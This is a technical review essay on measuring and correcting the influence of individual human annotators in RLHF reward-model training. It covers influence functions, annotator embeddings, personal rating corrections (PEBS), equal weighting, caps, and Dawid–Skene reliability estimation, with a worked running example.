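An annotator's total influence can be zero even when some of their labels do harm, for example if the labels improve the reward model's scores for recipes and damage its scores for medical advice by the same amount. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found a similar pattern among the people who wrote MNLI, one of the datasets in Geva and colleagues' study. Workers whose examples improved a model's performance on fiction and face-to-face conversation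 tended to worsen it on travel writing and government documents, or the other way round. A separate validation set for each topic would reveal this, as would reporting each annotator's positive and negative influence scores separately.

A wide spread in an annotator's influence scores also suggests that their total may be inaccurate. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, removed random groups of examples from the training data of three image classifiers. The more the influence scores within a group varied, the larger the error in the group's total tended to be. They got better estimates by splitting each group into two clusters and adjusting the weight of each cluster separately. They checked these estimates against a mathematical stand-in for retraining, and their groups were random, so the size of the improvement may differ for annotators.

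### Where adding up goes wrong

Influence functions assume small changes, but removing a prolific annotator is a large one. The running example is simple enough to compare the estimated effect with the actual one. Removing B, who made 5% of the comparisons, should raise the gap by an estimated 0.125, and it actually raises it by 0.137. Removing A, the annotator who matters most, should lower the gap by an estimated 0.5, to 0.89, which would keep the long answer ahead. It actually lowers the gap by 1.79, to −0.41, which puts the short answer ahead.

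The main reason is that the formula uses the Hessian of all 1,000 comparisons, though only 200 would remain once A's are removed. Using the Hessian of the remaining data gives a change of −2.5, which predicts the right winner but overstates the change. In this simple model, the estimate for someone with a share $s$ of the data needs to be multiplied by about $1/(1-s)$, which is 5 for A and 1.05 for B. If the 20 busiest annotators in Anthropic's data had equal shares of about 4%, the error would be small for any one of them but very large for all 20 together. However, the error depends on a person's share of the comparisons that bear on the same parameters. If one person made nearly all the comparisons about gardening, the estimate could be badly wrong on gardening even if that person made only 1% of the comparisons overall.

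On real data, Koh and colleagues found that summed influence estimates rank groups of training examples by their effect much more accurately than they predict the size of that effect. They retrained simple linear classifiers on five datasets, each time leaving out a group of between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and compared the actual effects with the estimates. The rank correlation was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the estimates were often far too small. For test loss, this tendency to underestimate did not hold for groups whose removal lowered the loss, which are the groups a developer would most want to find. They also proved that accurate ranking isn't guaranteed, and constructed datasets in which it fails.

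The study's closest test of summed influence on a real person's work used MNLI. It added up the influence of each worker's examples, then retrained the classifier without each worker in turn. The rank correlations between predicted and actual effects were 0.77 to 0.86. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples, about 9% of the dataset, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they helped. The main text reports that performance got worse without them, while an appendix says they lowered performance on many genres. The workers wrote sentences instead of choosing between answers, and the classifier was right only about half the time on a task with three options. The result is therefore encouraging but not conclusive for reward models.

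Adding up the separate effects of examples is especially unreliable when the examples are similar. If two comparisons are near-duplicates, removing either changes little because the other remains, so the sum of their separate effects can be far from the effect of removing both. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, built groups of deliberately similar examples and found that the rank correlation between these sums and the effects measured by retraining ranged from strong to almost zero. One annotator's comparisons are likely to form such a group, because they reflect the same taste and often the same favourite topics.

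Heo and colleagues' correction adds a term for every pair of examples in the group:

$$\text{change without } a \;\approx\; -\frac{I_a}{n}+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H_{\text{val}}\,\delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the estimated movement of the parameters and $H_{\text{val}}$ is the Hessian of the validation loss. The extra term is large when many examples push the parameters the same way. It improved the rank correlation in all six of their settings, by up to 0.67. It would not rescue the estimate for A, though. With B to E's choices as the validation set, removing A really lowers the loss by 0.38. The simple total gives 0.20 and the corrected version 0.18, because the correction accounts for the curve in the validation loss and leaves the underestimated movement as it was.

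The individual scores may also be unreliable, even before they are added up. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then tried to trace the models' harmful answers to the harmful examples. When half the mixture was harmful, DataInf ranked a harmful example as most influential 92.5% of the time. When only 8% was harmful, this fell to 7.3% for one model and 10% for the other. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts worked at least 96% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the failures of influence functions to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether training had reached a minimum, and the fact that a change in parameters doesn't necessarily change behaviour.

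Min and colleagues got much better results from the same approximation, with a similarly small share of bad labels. One likely reason is that they measured influence on a whole validation set, which averages out some of the noise, while Li and colleagues traced one answer at a time. The two studies also looked for different kinds of bad examples. Comparing representations easily distinguishes a harmful instruction from a recipe, but flipping a comparison changes only its label, not the two answers. This may be why distance-based methods did so poorly in Min and colleagues' tests.

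### Reweighting and rewriting

An accurate influence score is useful only if acting on it changes the model. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, without a reward model. They wanted to change how often a language model declines to answer questions that have no answer. For each of four models, they selected the training examples with the most helpful and most harmful influence on this behaviour, 2.5% of the data at a time. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the answers.

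Deleting or reweighting influential examples had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, and larger changes to the weights didn't help. Rewriting the answers shifted the behaviour strongly in whichever direction the researchers chose, and usually more than rewriting random examples did. The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests. On one test, where higher scores are safer, the original model scored 0.79. Deleting influential examples from either end of the ranking gave 0.78. Rewriting the supposedly helpful examples as refusals gave 0.88, compared with 0.80 for random examples. Rewriting influential examples to comply with the requests lowered the score to as little as 0.33, but doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.35. In that case, the content of the new answers mattered far more than which examples were rewritten.

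Rosser and Lee also got weak results from deletion in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They tried many methods of finding the fine-tuning examples behind traits such as heavy use of bold text, but removing those examples and retraining hardly changed most of the traits. If a trait has many sources, the remaining examples may be enough to teach it. A preference that comes mainly from one prolific annotator could be easier to remove, as it is in the running example, but neither study tested such data.

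Acting on influence has so far improved reward models only slightly. *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (Wang, Xie and Nakayama, 2026) studied a model that scores generated videos on five qualities. It used each example's influence on its own loss, which requires no validation set and tends to be high for labels that are wrong or unusually hard to learn. Removing the examples with the highest influence scores on any one quality raised the average rank correlation with the test ratings from 68.3 to 69.6 out of 100, and giving them less weight raised it to 69.4. Removing examples by one overall influence score lowered it to 67.8. A label can evidently be reliable for one quality and misleading for another, which is another reason not to reduce an annotator to a single number.

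For comparisons, the closest equivalent to rewriting an answer is reversing the label, as Min and colleagues did. In the running example, deleting one choice of the long answer removes an upward pull of 0.2 on the gap. Reversing that choice also adds a downward pull of 0.8, for a total change of 1.0. Reversal therefore has five times the effect of deletion, and the ratio grows as the reward model becomes more confident in the original choice.

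That power is a reason for caution if the label records an honest preference. Reversing A's choices would record the developer's view as A's, and if someone who dislikes long answers made the validation set, a developer following the influence scores would do this hundreds of times. The developer could instead send the highest-scoring comparisons to several other annotators and reverse only the labels that most of them reject.

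## Models that include the annotator's identity

A developer who has annotator identifiers can train the model with the identity of the person who made each judgment, so that it can predict different choices for different people. Developers use influence functions, by contrast, to look for an annotator's effect after training. In the running example, a model that includes identity can give the long answer a 90% chance of being chosen by A and a 40% chance of being chosen by any other annotator. Pair accuracy on new choices by B to E then rises from 40% to 60%, while accuracy on A's choices stays at 90%.

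Even with better predictions, the developer still has to decide whose preferences the policy should follow, because training requires a single score for each answer, based on either one person or an average. If a user has already supplied some judgments, the score can reflect that user's preferences. Otherwise, the developer has to choose how much weight to give each annotator.

### A learned vector for each annotator

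In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave BERT and similar small language models two extra inputs, and tested them on eight datasets of text labelled by people, such as tweets judged offensive or not. The first input, an annotator embedding, is a list of numbers for each person that starts out random and changes during training. The second, an annotation embedding, is the average of the vectors for the labels that the person gave to other texts. Someone who usually answers "negative" gets an average close to the vector for "negative". The model multiplies each embedding by a weight that depends on the text, then adds the result to its representation of the text.

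On a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators, the two embeddings together raised BERT's accuracy from 47.1% to 64.6%. Four annotators scored one sentence in that dataset, about readers who had faced age discrimination, as −1, 0, −2 and −2. BERT predicted −1 for all four from the text alone, and −1, 0, −1 and −2 with the embeddings.

Some of this improvement may come from simple habits, such as an annotator's tendency to favor one label. On the same dataset, always guessing each annotator's most common label, without reading the text, was right 49.5% of the time, better than BERT did from the text alone. The gains were smaller on other datasets. In the one most like preference data, where people picked the funnier of two texts, the annotator embedding raised accuracy from 54.3% to 58.2%.

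How a model receives the annotator's identity can greatly affect its accuracy. When Deng and colleagues typed the annotator's code into the text, accuracy on a dataset of offensive tweets fell from 75.1% to 64.8%, although Geva and colleagues had seen small improvements from the same method. In *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024) added a new word to the model's vocabulary for each annotator, with its own trainable vector, and put that word at the end of the text. On all seven of their datasets, this did better than a more complex design with a separate output layer for each person. On a hate-speech dataset with 18 annotators, it raised the score for predicting individual labels from 68.5 to 76.5 out of 100. On two datasets, however, the model given only the text was better at predicting the majority's label.

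A learned vector doesn't help with annotators who weren't in the training data. When Deng and colleagues tested on new annotators, adding both embeddings to the text lowered accuracy on the sentiment dataset from 43.9% to 37.9%. On the other four large datasets they tested this way, the embeddings made little difference or made results slightly worse.

These experiments used labels from real individuals, but none trained a reward model. The vectors are also hard to interpret. A developer can see that annotator A's vector differs from B's without learning whether A likes long answers, flattery or bullet points.

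### Personal weights on readable features

Movva and colleagues replaced the opaque vector with a short list of features described in plain language. They represented each comparison as the numerical difference between its two answers, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses these numbers through a few active features. They used 32 features per dataset, with about four active for a typical pair. A language model then examined pairs where a feature was strong and described how the answers differed, such as "uses emojis".

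Averaged across datasets, these features captured only about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's advantage over guessing, but each one gets a weight that a developer can read. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues let the weight on each feature vary between annotators and estimated the spread. The most divisive feature was writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Its average weight was −0.37, so most people preferred lists, but the standard deviation between annotators was 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature. They estimated that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A pooled reward model would favor lists and so would be wrong about those annotators.

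They then tested whether a personal weight on this one feature improves predictions. They fitted a shared model to annotators with fewer than 100 annotations each. For each of the other annotators, they used up to 16 conversations to adjust the weight on paragraphs, with a penalty for moving it far from the shared value, and tested it on that person's remaining conversations. With all 16 conversations, AUC rose by 1.1%. The gain was small, but only one of the 32 weights was personal. A developer could choose to personalize formatting this way but not political preferences.

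Fitting the shared model only to less prolific annotators also keeps the busiest ones from influencing the starting point for everyone else, a side benefit the paper doesn't discuss.

Readable features can also help developers clean data when nobody knows who the annotators were. On LMArena, a public website where visitors vote on pairs of answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were for toxic or sexual content. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, was 46.2%, up from 8.9% before the change. Random guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on other subjects stayed within the margin of error.

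This is better evidence for relabelling than Min and colleagues' length experiment, because the test questions weren't used to choose which labels to reverse. But the new reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers overrode visitors' choices. The result doesn't show whether a few heavy users cast most of those votes.

### A personal slope and offset

PEBS, the method that Raj tested on PRISM, makes a much smaller adjustment. It leaves the reward model alone and corrects only how its scores translate into each person's ratings. PRISM's participants rated answers from 0 to 100 as well as choosing between them. One person might give most answers between 70 and 90, while another uses the whole scale. PEBS describes annotator $a$ with a straight line:

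$$\text{rating} = b_a\, r(x,y) + c_a + \text{noise}.$$

The slope $b_a$ is how many points annotator $a$'s rating rises when the reward score rises by one. The offset $c_a$ is the rating annotator $a$ would give an answer with a reward score of zero.

Fitting a line to each person's ratings is easy, but a line fitted to six ratings is mostly noise. Shrinkage deals with this by moving each person's estimate towards the group average:

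$$\hat b_a^{\,\text{shrunk}} = \omega_a\,\hat b_a + (1-\omega_a)\,b_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_a=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_a}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true slopes across annotators, and $V_a$ is the variance of the error in this annotator's own estimate, which falls as the person supplies more ratings. If people differ a lot and this person has rated many answers, $\omega_a$ is close to 1 and the estimate barely changes. The estimate moves close to the group average when $\omega_a$ is near 0, which happens if people are alike or this person has rated very few answers. PEBS estimates $\tau^2$ by subtracting the average $V_a$ from the variance of the fitted slopes, because noise makes the fitted slopes vary more than the true ones. It treats the offsets the same way.

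On PRISM, Raj estimates that the offsets have a variance of 115.7 between annotators, or a standard deviation of about 11 points. The leftover noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 23.5 points, so for an offset measured at the annotator's average reward score, $V_a$ is about $23.5^2/n_a$, or $552/n_a$, where $n_a$ is the number of ratings. An annotator with six ratings gets a weight of $115.7/(115.7+92)\approx0.56$. If those ratings suggest that the annotator scores 20 points above average, PEBS puts the offset only 11 points above average. With 144 ratings, the most that any PRISM participant supplied, the weight is 0.97 and the offset is 19 points above average.

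Raj fitted these lines for 1,394 annotators and tested them on ratings left out of the fit. The table gives the root mean squared error, which weights large errors more heavily than small ones.

| Correction applied to the reward score | Error (points out of 100) | Compared with one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Each person's own line | 23.73 | −7.02% |
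| Each person's own line, with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Even the best version is off by about 23 points. Most of the improvement comes from giving each person a separate line, and shrinkage adds another 0.4 points. Shrinkage helps more for people with little data. Shrunk lines beat the common line once a person had supplied five ratings, while unshrunk lines needed 20 to match it.

### Why the correction can't reorder answers

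The share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly was 0.6834 with the common line and 0.6834 with the personal ones. This had to happen. Take two answers with reward scores $r_1>r_2$ and apply the same person's line to both:

$$(b_a r_1+c_a)-(b_a r_2+c_a)=b_a\,(r_1-r_2).$$

The offset cancels in the difference between two answers' scores. A positive slope keeps the sign of that difference, so any number of answers stay in the same order. Only a negative slope could reverse the order, and just one of the 1,394 annotators had one after shrinkage (−0.33).

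This is a serious limit for annotators like B to E. The pooled reward model in the running example puts the long answer 1.39 ahead, but B's choices imply it should be 0.41 behind. A straight line can fit B's choices only with a slope of about −0.3, which would also make B appear to dislike accuracy, politeness and everything else the reward model scores highly. Shrinkage would then pull the slope back towards the group's positive value. Personal weights on features avoid this problem, because B's weight on length can be negative while the weight on accuracy stays positive.

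The same algebra limits how PEBS can change a policy. At the training optimum described earlier, the policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. If we replace $r$ with one person's corrected score, the offset multiplies every answer's probability by the same factor and cancels out. The slope has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $b_a$. So for one person, the correction can change how strongly training pushes the policy towards the answers the shared reward model already favoured, but not the direction of the push.

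### Where the improvement comes from

Most of the 8.58% reduction in error came from the personal offsets, which alone reduced it by 7.46%. Personal slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. When Raj scrambled the reward scores so that they carried no information about the answers, the gain from the offsets remained, because learning that some people give high marks doesn't require a reward model. Only the small gain from the slopes depended on real reward scores.

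Raj argues that the correction could still matter for training, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends on the size of a score gap as well as its direction. On held-out comparisons, that loss improved by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero. He attributes the improvement to a minority of annotators with unusual offsets. This is puzzling, because offsets cancel when one person compares two answers, so any improvement should come from the slopes. On four datasets of ratings, a formula forecast the gain from the correction to within 0.2 points. On MultiPref, where people say how strongly they prefer one answer to another, the same formula predicted a gain of 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. The formula assumes bell-shaped variation, which five-step preference labels don't have. PEBS therefore suits ratings better than comparisons so far.

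The method also failed badly with some base models, the language models from which the reward models were built. These tests used HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five scores for each answer (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) as if they came from five people. When the reward models were trained to predict coherence, the correction cut the coherence error by 42% for one base model, but made it 2.7 times as large for Llama-3-8B and roughly doubled it for Yi-1.5-34B. The scores from those two models were bunched closely together, though Raj doesn't claim that this caused the failure. The results may not carry over to real annotators, and on PRISM the correction worked with all three base models he tried. Still, a developer would be wise to check it on held-out ratings before using it.

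In a small test, Raj trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on PRISM prompts, once with a public reward model's raw scores and once with corrected scores. The policy trained on raw scores collapsed after moving a moderate distance from its starting point. The policy trained on corrected scores did not collapse, and it finished 2.16 points higher on a judge's score. Under ideal training, one person's line couldn't produce such a gap at the same distance from the starting model, so the cause is probably the combining of people with different slopes, or the way practical training handles very large scores. The test used only one policy and one reward model, which is too few to separate these explanations.

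In another experiment, he relabelled PRISM's comparisons with the corrected scores and trained new policies directly on them. Pair accuracy for people left out of training rose by 8.8 points with one model and 12.9 with another. The personal lines may have contributed little to these gains. A line with a positive slope doesn't change which response scores higher, so relabelling with the plain reward model should give nearly the same labels. A comparison with labels made that way would show whether personal correction added anything.

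### Prolific annotators and the group average

Shrinkage pulls the estimates for annotators with little data towards the group average. PEBS computes that average by weighting each annotator's slope by $1/V_a$, the precision of the estimate. Precision grows in proportion to the number of ratings, so prolific annotators have more influence on the average, and therefore on the estimates for annotators with little data.

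Suppose A has supplied 800 ratings and B to E 50 each, on answers with equally varied reward scores. A has 80% of the weight in the group average. If A's slope is 10 and everyone else's is 2, the group average is 8.4, whereas a plain average of the five people would be 3.6. With a shrinkage weight of 0.7, B's slope moves from 2 to 3.9, while A's hardly moves. With the plain average, B's slope would move only to 2.5.

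Statisticians who combine the results of many studies often weight by $1/(\tau^2+V_a)$ instead, because even a perfectly measured individual is only one person. In the example, this would cut A's weight from 80% to 26%. The change would matter much more on data as concentrated as Anthropic's than on PRISM, where nobody supplied more than 144 ratings.

Changing the average still leaves the shared reward model, which prolific annotators have already shaped, as it was.

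Shrinkage can also make estimates worse. PEBS reduced the error for 1,002 of the 1,394 annotators and increased it for the other 392, or 28.1%. Results varied most among annotators with few ratings, because their estimates move furthest. If one of them really does score unusually, shrinkage pulls the estimate towards the average and away from the correct value. Raj recommends a separate check on minority annotators wherever they matter to the decision.

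### Whom these models predict well

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, looked for the same pattern by running 15 algorithms that predict individual people's ratings on 46 English datasets covering subjects such as hate speech, politeness and humour. For each annotator, they measured how often others rated the same text differently and what share of the texts the annotator had left unrated. They then tested, within each dataset, whether the algorithms' errors were larger for annotators who scored higher on either measure.

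The average squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared rating range for each standard deviation by which an annotator disagreed more than usual. On a 100-point scale, that would raise a typical error from 23 points to about 28. Supplying fewer labels had no significant effect. The estimate was 0.001, with a margin of error from −0.001 to 0.003, so any benefit from supplying more was small.

Sarumi and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite. In their experiments with up to 18 annotators, modelling individuals tended to bring larger gains when there were more labels (a correlation of 0.42), though on most datasets the gains levelled off after a couple of hundred labels per person. But they compared whole datasets of different sizes, whereas Lowmanstone and colleagues compared people within the same dataset. The two results could both hold if extra labels improve the parts of a model that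 all annotators share, because one person's 800 labels would then improve the predictions for other people too.

The newer result applies to algorithms that take the annotator's identity as input, so prolific annotators may still have an advantage in ordinary RLHF. A pooled reward model, which doesn't use that identity, predicts annotator A well purely because A supplied most of the data.

It is also unclear what kind of disagreement causes the problem. Annotators may disagree with others because they hold a coherent but unpopular view, which should be predictable in principle, or because they click at random, which nobody could predict. Lowmanstone and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that the algorithms favour people with popular opinions. That may be right, but the study is correlational and relied on each dataset's own quality checks to remove careless work.

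### What an identity effect doesn't prove

If adding the annotator's identity improves predictions, then something differed between the annotators or their work. It needn't have been their taste.

Annotators who give numerical ratings may simply use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments of aesthetics, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of each annotator's scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. The experts agreed more closely with the group's overall ranking when they compared pairs than when they gave scores. An offset in PEBS could likewise reflect only a habit of giving high numbers.

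Having all annotators rate the same items helps to separate how they use the scale from which outputs they prefer. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators scored the output of eight systems on the same 290 items. Their average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, so they used the scale very differently. They also favoured different systems, by far more than residual noise could explain. Once the analysis accounted for these different preferences, the scores didn't show that any system was better than the rest. If each annotator had rated different items, researchers couldn't have told whether one with a high average was generous or had received better output.

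Prompts are a particular problem in PRISM because participants wrote their own. Someone who asks for recipes may give high ratings just because language models are good at recipes. The reward score should account for part of that effect, but whatever it misses ends up in the personal line. When Raj tested on whole conversations that the fit had not used, the gain fell from 8.58% to 5.88%. About a third of the original gain may therefore have come from features of particular conversations, though each line was also fitted to less data.

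His second dataset, PluriHarms, makes it less likely that the gain comes entirely from which prompts each person rated. It has 15,000 harmfulness ratings from 100 people on 150 prompts, exactly as many as if everyone had rated every prompt once. The correction reduced the error there by 9.66%. With everyone rating the same prompts, that gain can't come from who got which prompt, although it could still come from differences in how people use the rating scale.

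Error is harder to rule out, because a person can be consistently careless, such as by always picking the first answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest comparing how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as violence, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts that person rated. Ratings that vary as much within the theme as across the random sets may not reflect a settled view. The comparison needs at least five ratings per theme from each person, and someone who gives every prompt the same rating would need a different check.

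*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that conditions during annotation alter an annotator's state and distort their labels. An identifier would then partly reflect how someone felt on a particular day. When Raj fitted PRISM's lines to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the gain was 7.55%, so the differences lasted at least as long as each person's data collection, which could have been short.

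Developers can plan for these problems when they assign the work. Random assignment gives each annotator a similar mix of prompts on average, if each person gets enough of them. Giving several annotators the same items allows direct comparisons between them. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes a small design in which six annotators each judged two items that all of them shared and ten items of their own, balanced so that everyone saw the same kinds of prompts and models. The shared items took up only 12 of the 72 tasks. Two items are enough to show that an annotator has seriously misunderstood the instructions, but far too few to measure that person's taste.

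Demographic information is a poor substitute for annotator identifiers. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained the slopes and offsets on PRISM. Only the link between gender and offset remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Movva and colleagues did find group differences in Community Alignment. For example, the preference for paragraphs over lists varied with age, education and gender, and the weight on environmental sustainability varied with politics. Both results can hold because a large dataset can reveal real differences between groups even when people within each group differ much more.

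## Whether filtering or reweighting annotators changes outcomes

A developer with annotator identifiers can also keep a single reward model and change how much each person's choices count. PEBS rescales each person's scores without changing pair accuracy, whereas reweighting can change which answer the reward model prefers. Reweighting is simple to compute, but there is little evidence on how it affects a trained policy, and the best tests with real individuals weight people by how reliable they seem rather than giving them an equal say.

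### Four interventions

Let $\Delta_i$ be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one in comparison $i$, and let $a(i)$ be the person who made that comparison. The weighted loss is

$$L_w=-\,\frac{\sum_i w_{a(i)}\,\log\sigma(\Delta_i)}{\sum_i w_{a(i)}} .$$

Pooled training sets every weight $w_a$ to 1. To count each person equally, a developer sets $w_a=1/n_a$, where $n_a$ is the number of comparisons that person made. A cap of $c$ comparisons per person sets $w_a=\min(1,c/n_a)$, which reduces the weight only for people who made more than $c$ comparisons. Weighting by reliability sets $w_a$ to an estimate of how often the person is right, and removing someone sets $w_a=0$.

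The table applies all of these except reliability weighting to the running example, in which A made 800 comparisons and B to E made 50 each.

| Intervention | A's share of the weight | Long answer wins | Gap | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 1.39 | 1,000 |
| Cap of 200 per person | 50% | 65% | 0.62 | 640 |
| Equal weight per person | 20% | 50% | 0 | 308 |
| Removing A | 0% | 40% | −0.41 | 200 |

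Developers have to decide whose judgment is better when they weight annotators by reliability or remove some of them, but not when they use equal weights or caps. Most of the problems with reliability weights and removal come from how developers make that decision.

### What balance costs

The last column of the table is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give an equally precise estimate if all the comparisons were independent and equally noisy:

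$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} .$$

If each person has equal weight, each of A's 800 comparisons has a weight of 1/800 and each of the others' 50 has a weight of 1/50. Each person's weights add up to 1, so the total is 5. The squared weights add up to $800/800^2+200/50^2=0.08125$, so the effective number of comparisons is $5^2/0.08125\approx308$. The developer's 1,000 comparisons give only the precision of 308 because four-fifths of the total weight is now on the 200 that B to E made. The effective number of annotators rises from 1.54 to 5.

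Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much A differs from the others. Suppose the developer wants the average preference of the five people. The pooled win rate of 80% has a standard error of only 1.1 percentage points, but it is 30 points away from that average. The equally weighted estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points and is right on average. If A had the same taste as everyone else, though, equal weighting would only add noise. For win rates near 50%, equal weighting gives the smaller expected squared error once A's rate differs from the others' by more than about 4 points. On a topic with a tenth as many comparisons, split the same way, the difference would have to exceed about 12 points.

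Equal weighting gives too much influence to annotators who made very few comparisons. If a sixth annotator makes a single comparison, it gets a sixth of the total weight, and the effective sample size falls from 308 to 33. With a cap of 50, that comparison keeps a weight of 1 and the effective sample size stays at about 309. It's also better to apply a cap by lowering weights than by discarding the excess comparisons. Keeping a random 50 of A's comparisons would balance the five original annotators just as well but reduce the effective sample size to 250.

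These calculations assume that a change in win rates produces the matching change in a reward model's scores, which may not happen in practice. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports training reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on datasets with several annotators per pair, once on the majority's choice and once on every annotator's label separately. In theory, training on the separate labels should produce small score gaps where annotators disagree. But the reward models separated the answers in disputed pairs about as decisively as those in pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice. A developer who reweights a dataset to an even split may therefore not get the gap of zero shown in the table.

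### Equal weights and caps on a trained policy

No published study appears to have taken real comparisons divided unevenly among annotators, weighted the annotators equally or capped each one's contribution, and compared the resulting policy with one trained on the same data pooled in the ordinary way.

The privacy method of Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a test of reweighting, because it counts each person once and they trained policies with it. But everyone in their experiments contributed the same number of comparisons, so averaging by person gave the same result as averaging by comparison. The method's outlier filter always keeps a person whose gradient is close to those of at least two-thirds of the people sampled, always drops someone close to fewer than half, and decides at random in between. It could therefore drop a minority with clear, shared preferences as easily as someone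 who clicks carelessly.

Other experiments weight groups of people. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), each group, defined for example by age, region or political leaning, supplies one reward signal, and a server combines the signals to train the policy. When the groups' rewards are nearly uniform, the server takes a plain average. Otherwise it adjusts each group's weight according to how well the policy has served that group so far. *APPA* (2026) uses a similar scheme with a stricter threshold, which keeps the adjustment on for most of training. It reports a better balance between fairness and overall alignment than with fixed weights. However, each group's signal merges its members' preferences, so a prolific member could dominate the group's signal without affecting the group's weight.

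A direct test would need at least three policies: one trained on the pooled data, one trained with annotators weighted equally, and one trained on a random subset of the pooled data that matches the effective sample size under equal weighting. Without the third, a worse result from equal weighting could be due only to the noise added by a smaller effective sample.

### Estimating who is reliable

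Reliability weighting has a longer history. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate people's error rates without an answer key. It needs several people to label the same items, and for comparisons it works as follows:

1. Guess the better answer in each pair, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each person's error rates by checking their choices against those guesses.
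3. Guess the better answers again, giving more say to people with low error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, write the two repeated steps as

$$\gamma_{it}=\frac{\pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'}\pi_{t'}\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}},\qquad C^{(j)}_{tk}=\frac{\sum_i\gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i\gamma_{it}} .$$

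Here $y_{ij}$ is person $j$'s label on pair $i$, and $\gamma_{it}$ is the current probability that the true label is $t$. The table $C^{(j)}$ gives the probability that person $j$ answers $k$ when the true label is $t$, and $\pi_t$ is how common true label $t$ is overall. The products run over the people who labelled pair $i$, and the sums in the second formula run over the pairs that person $j$ labelled. No round lowers the probability of the observed labels, so the procedure converges, though not necessarily to the best solution.

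If each annotator has a single accuracy $a$ and both answers are equally likely beforehand, an annotator's vote has weight $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. The weight is 2.20 at an estimated accuracy of 90% and 0.41 at 60%, so one annotator at 90% can outvote up to five at 60%. At 50% the weight is zero, and below 50% the vote counts against the answer the annotator chose.

Filtering or reweighting annotators works well when items have a right answer, annotators make mistakes independently, and most items have several labels. Preference data often meets none of these conditions.

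### When the consensus is one person's taste

If only one person labelled each pair, the procedure has no other labels to check theirs against. If it starts by assuming that annotator A is right 70% of the time, it gives each of A's labels a 70% probability of being right. It then averages those probabilities to get a new estimate of A's accuracy, which is again 70%. If it starts from a majority vote instead, A's label is the only vote on each pair, so A always matches the majority and gets an estimated accuracy of 100%.

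A few shared items help, but the items that only A labels can mask the disagreement on them. Suppose A labels 800 pairs, and two of B to E also label each of 100 of those pairs, for 50 labels each, and both disagree with A every time. A majority vote counts A as wrong on those 100 pairs and right on the 700 that only A labeled, so A's first estimated accuracy is 87.5%. A version of the method that commits to the most likely answer in every round never lowers that estimate. A version that keeps probabilities lowers it slowly, to 77%, then 67%, and below 50% only on the sixth estimate. A developer who stopped after a couple of rounds would rate A as fairly reliable.

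Having everyone label every pair removes this problem but leaves a harder one. The labels don't show whether annotators in the minority are wrong or want something else. Suppose ten people judge the same pairs, and six always prefer the long answer while four always prefer the short one. Under majority vote, the long answer counts as correct, so the six get perfect scores and the four get zero. The procedure then treats a minority annotator's choice of the short answer as evidence that the long one is better. If two of the six switched to the short answer, it would count as correct instead. The four who had always chosen it would go from zero to perfect scores, and the four still choosing the long answer would go from perfect scores to zero.

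The fuller version, with a table of error rates for each annotator, doesn't solve this. It can detect that an annotator often declares ties or favours whichever answer appears first, because the labels record ties and positions. But they don't record length, so if long answers appear equally often in both positions, a preference for short answers looks like frequent mistakes in both directions.

### Reliability-aware training with real annotators

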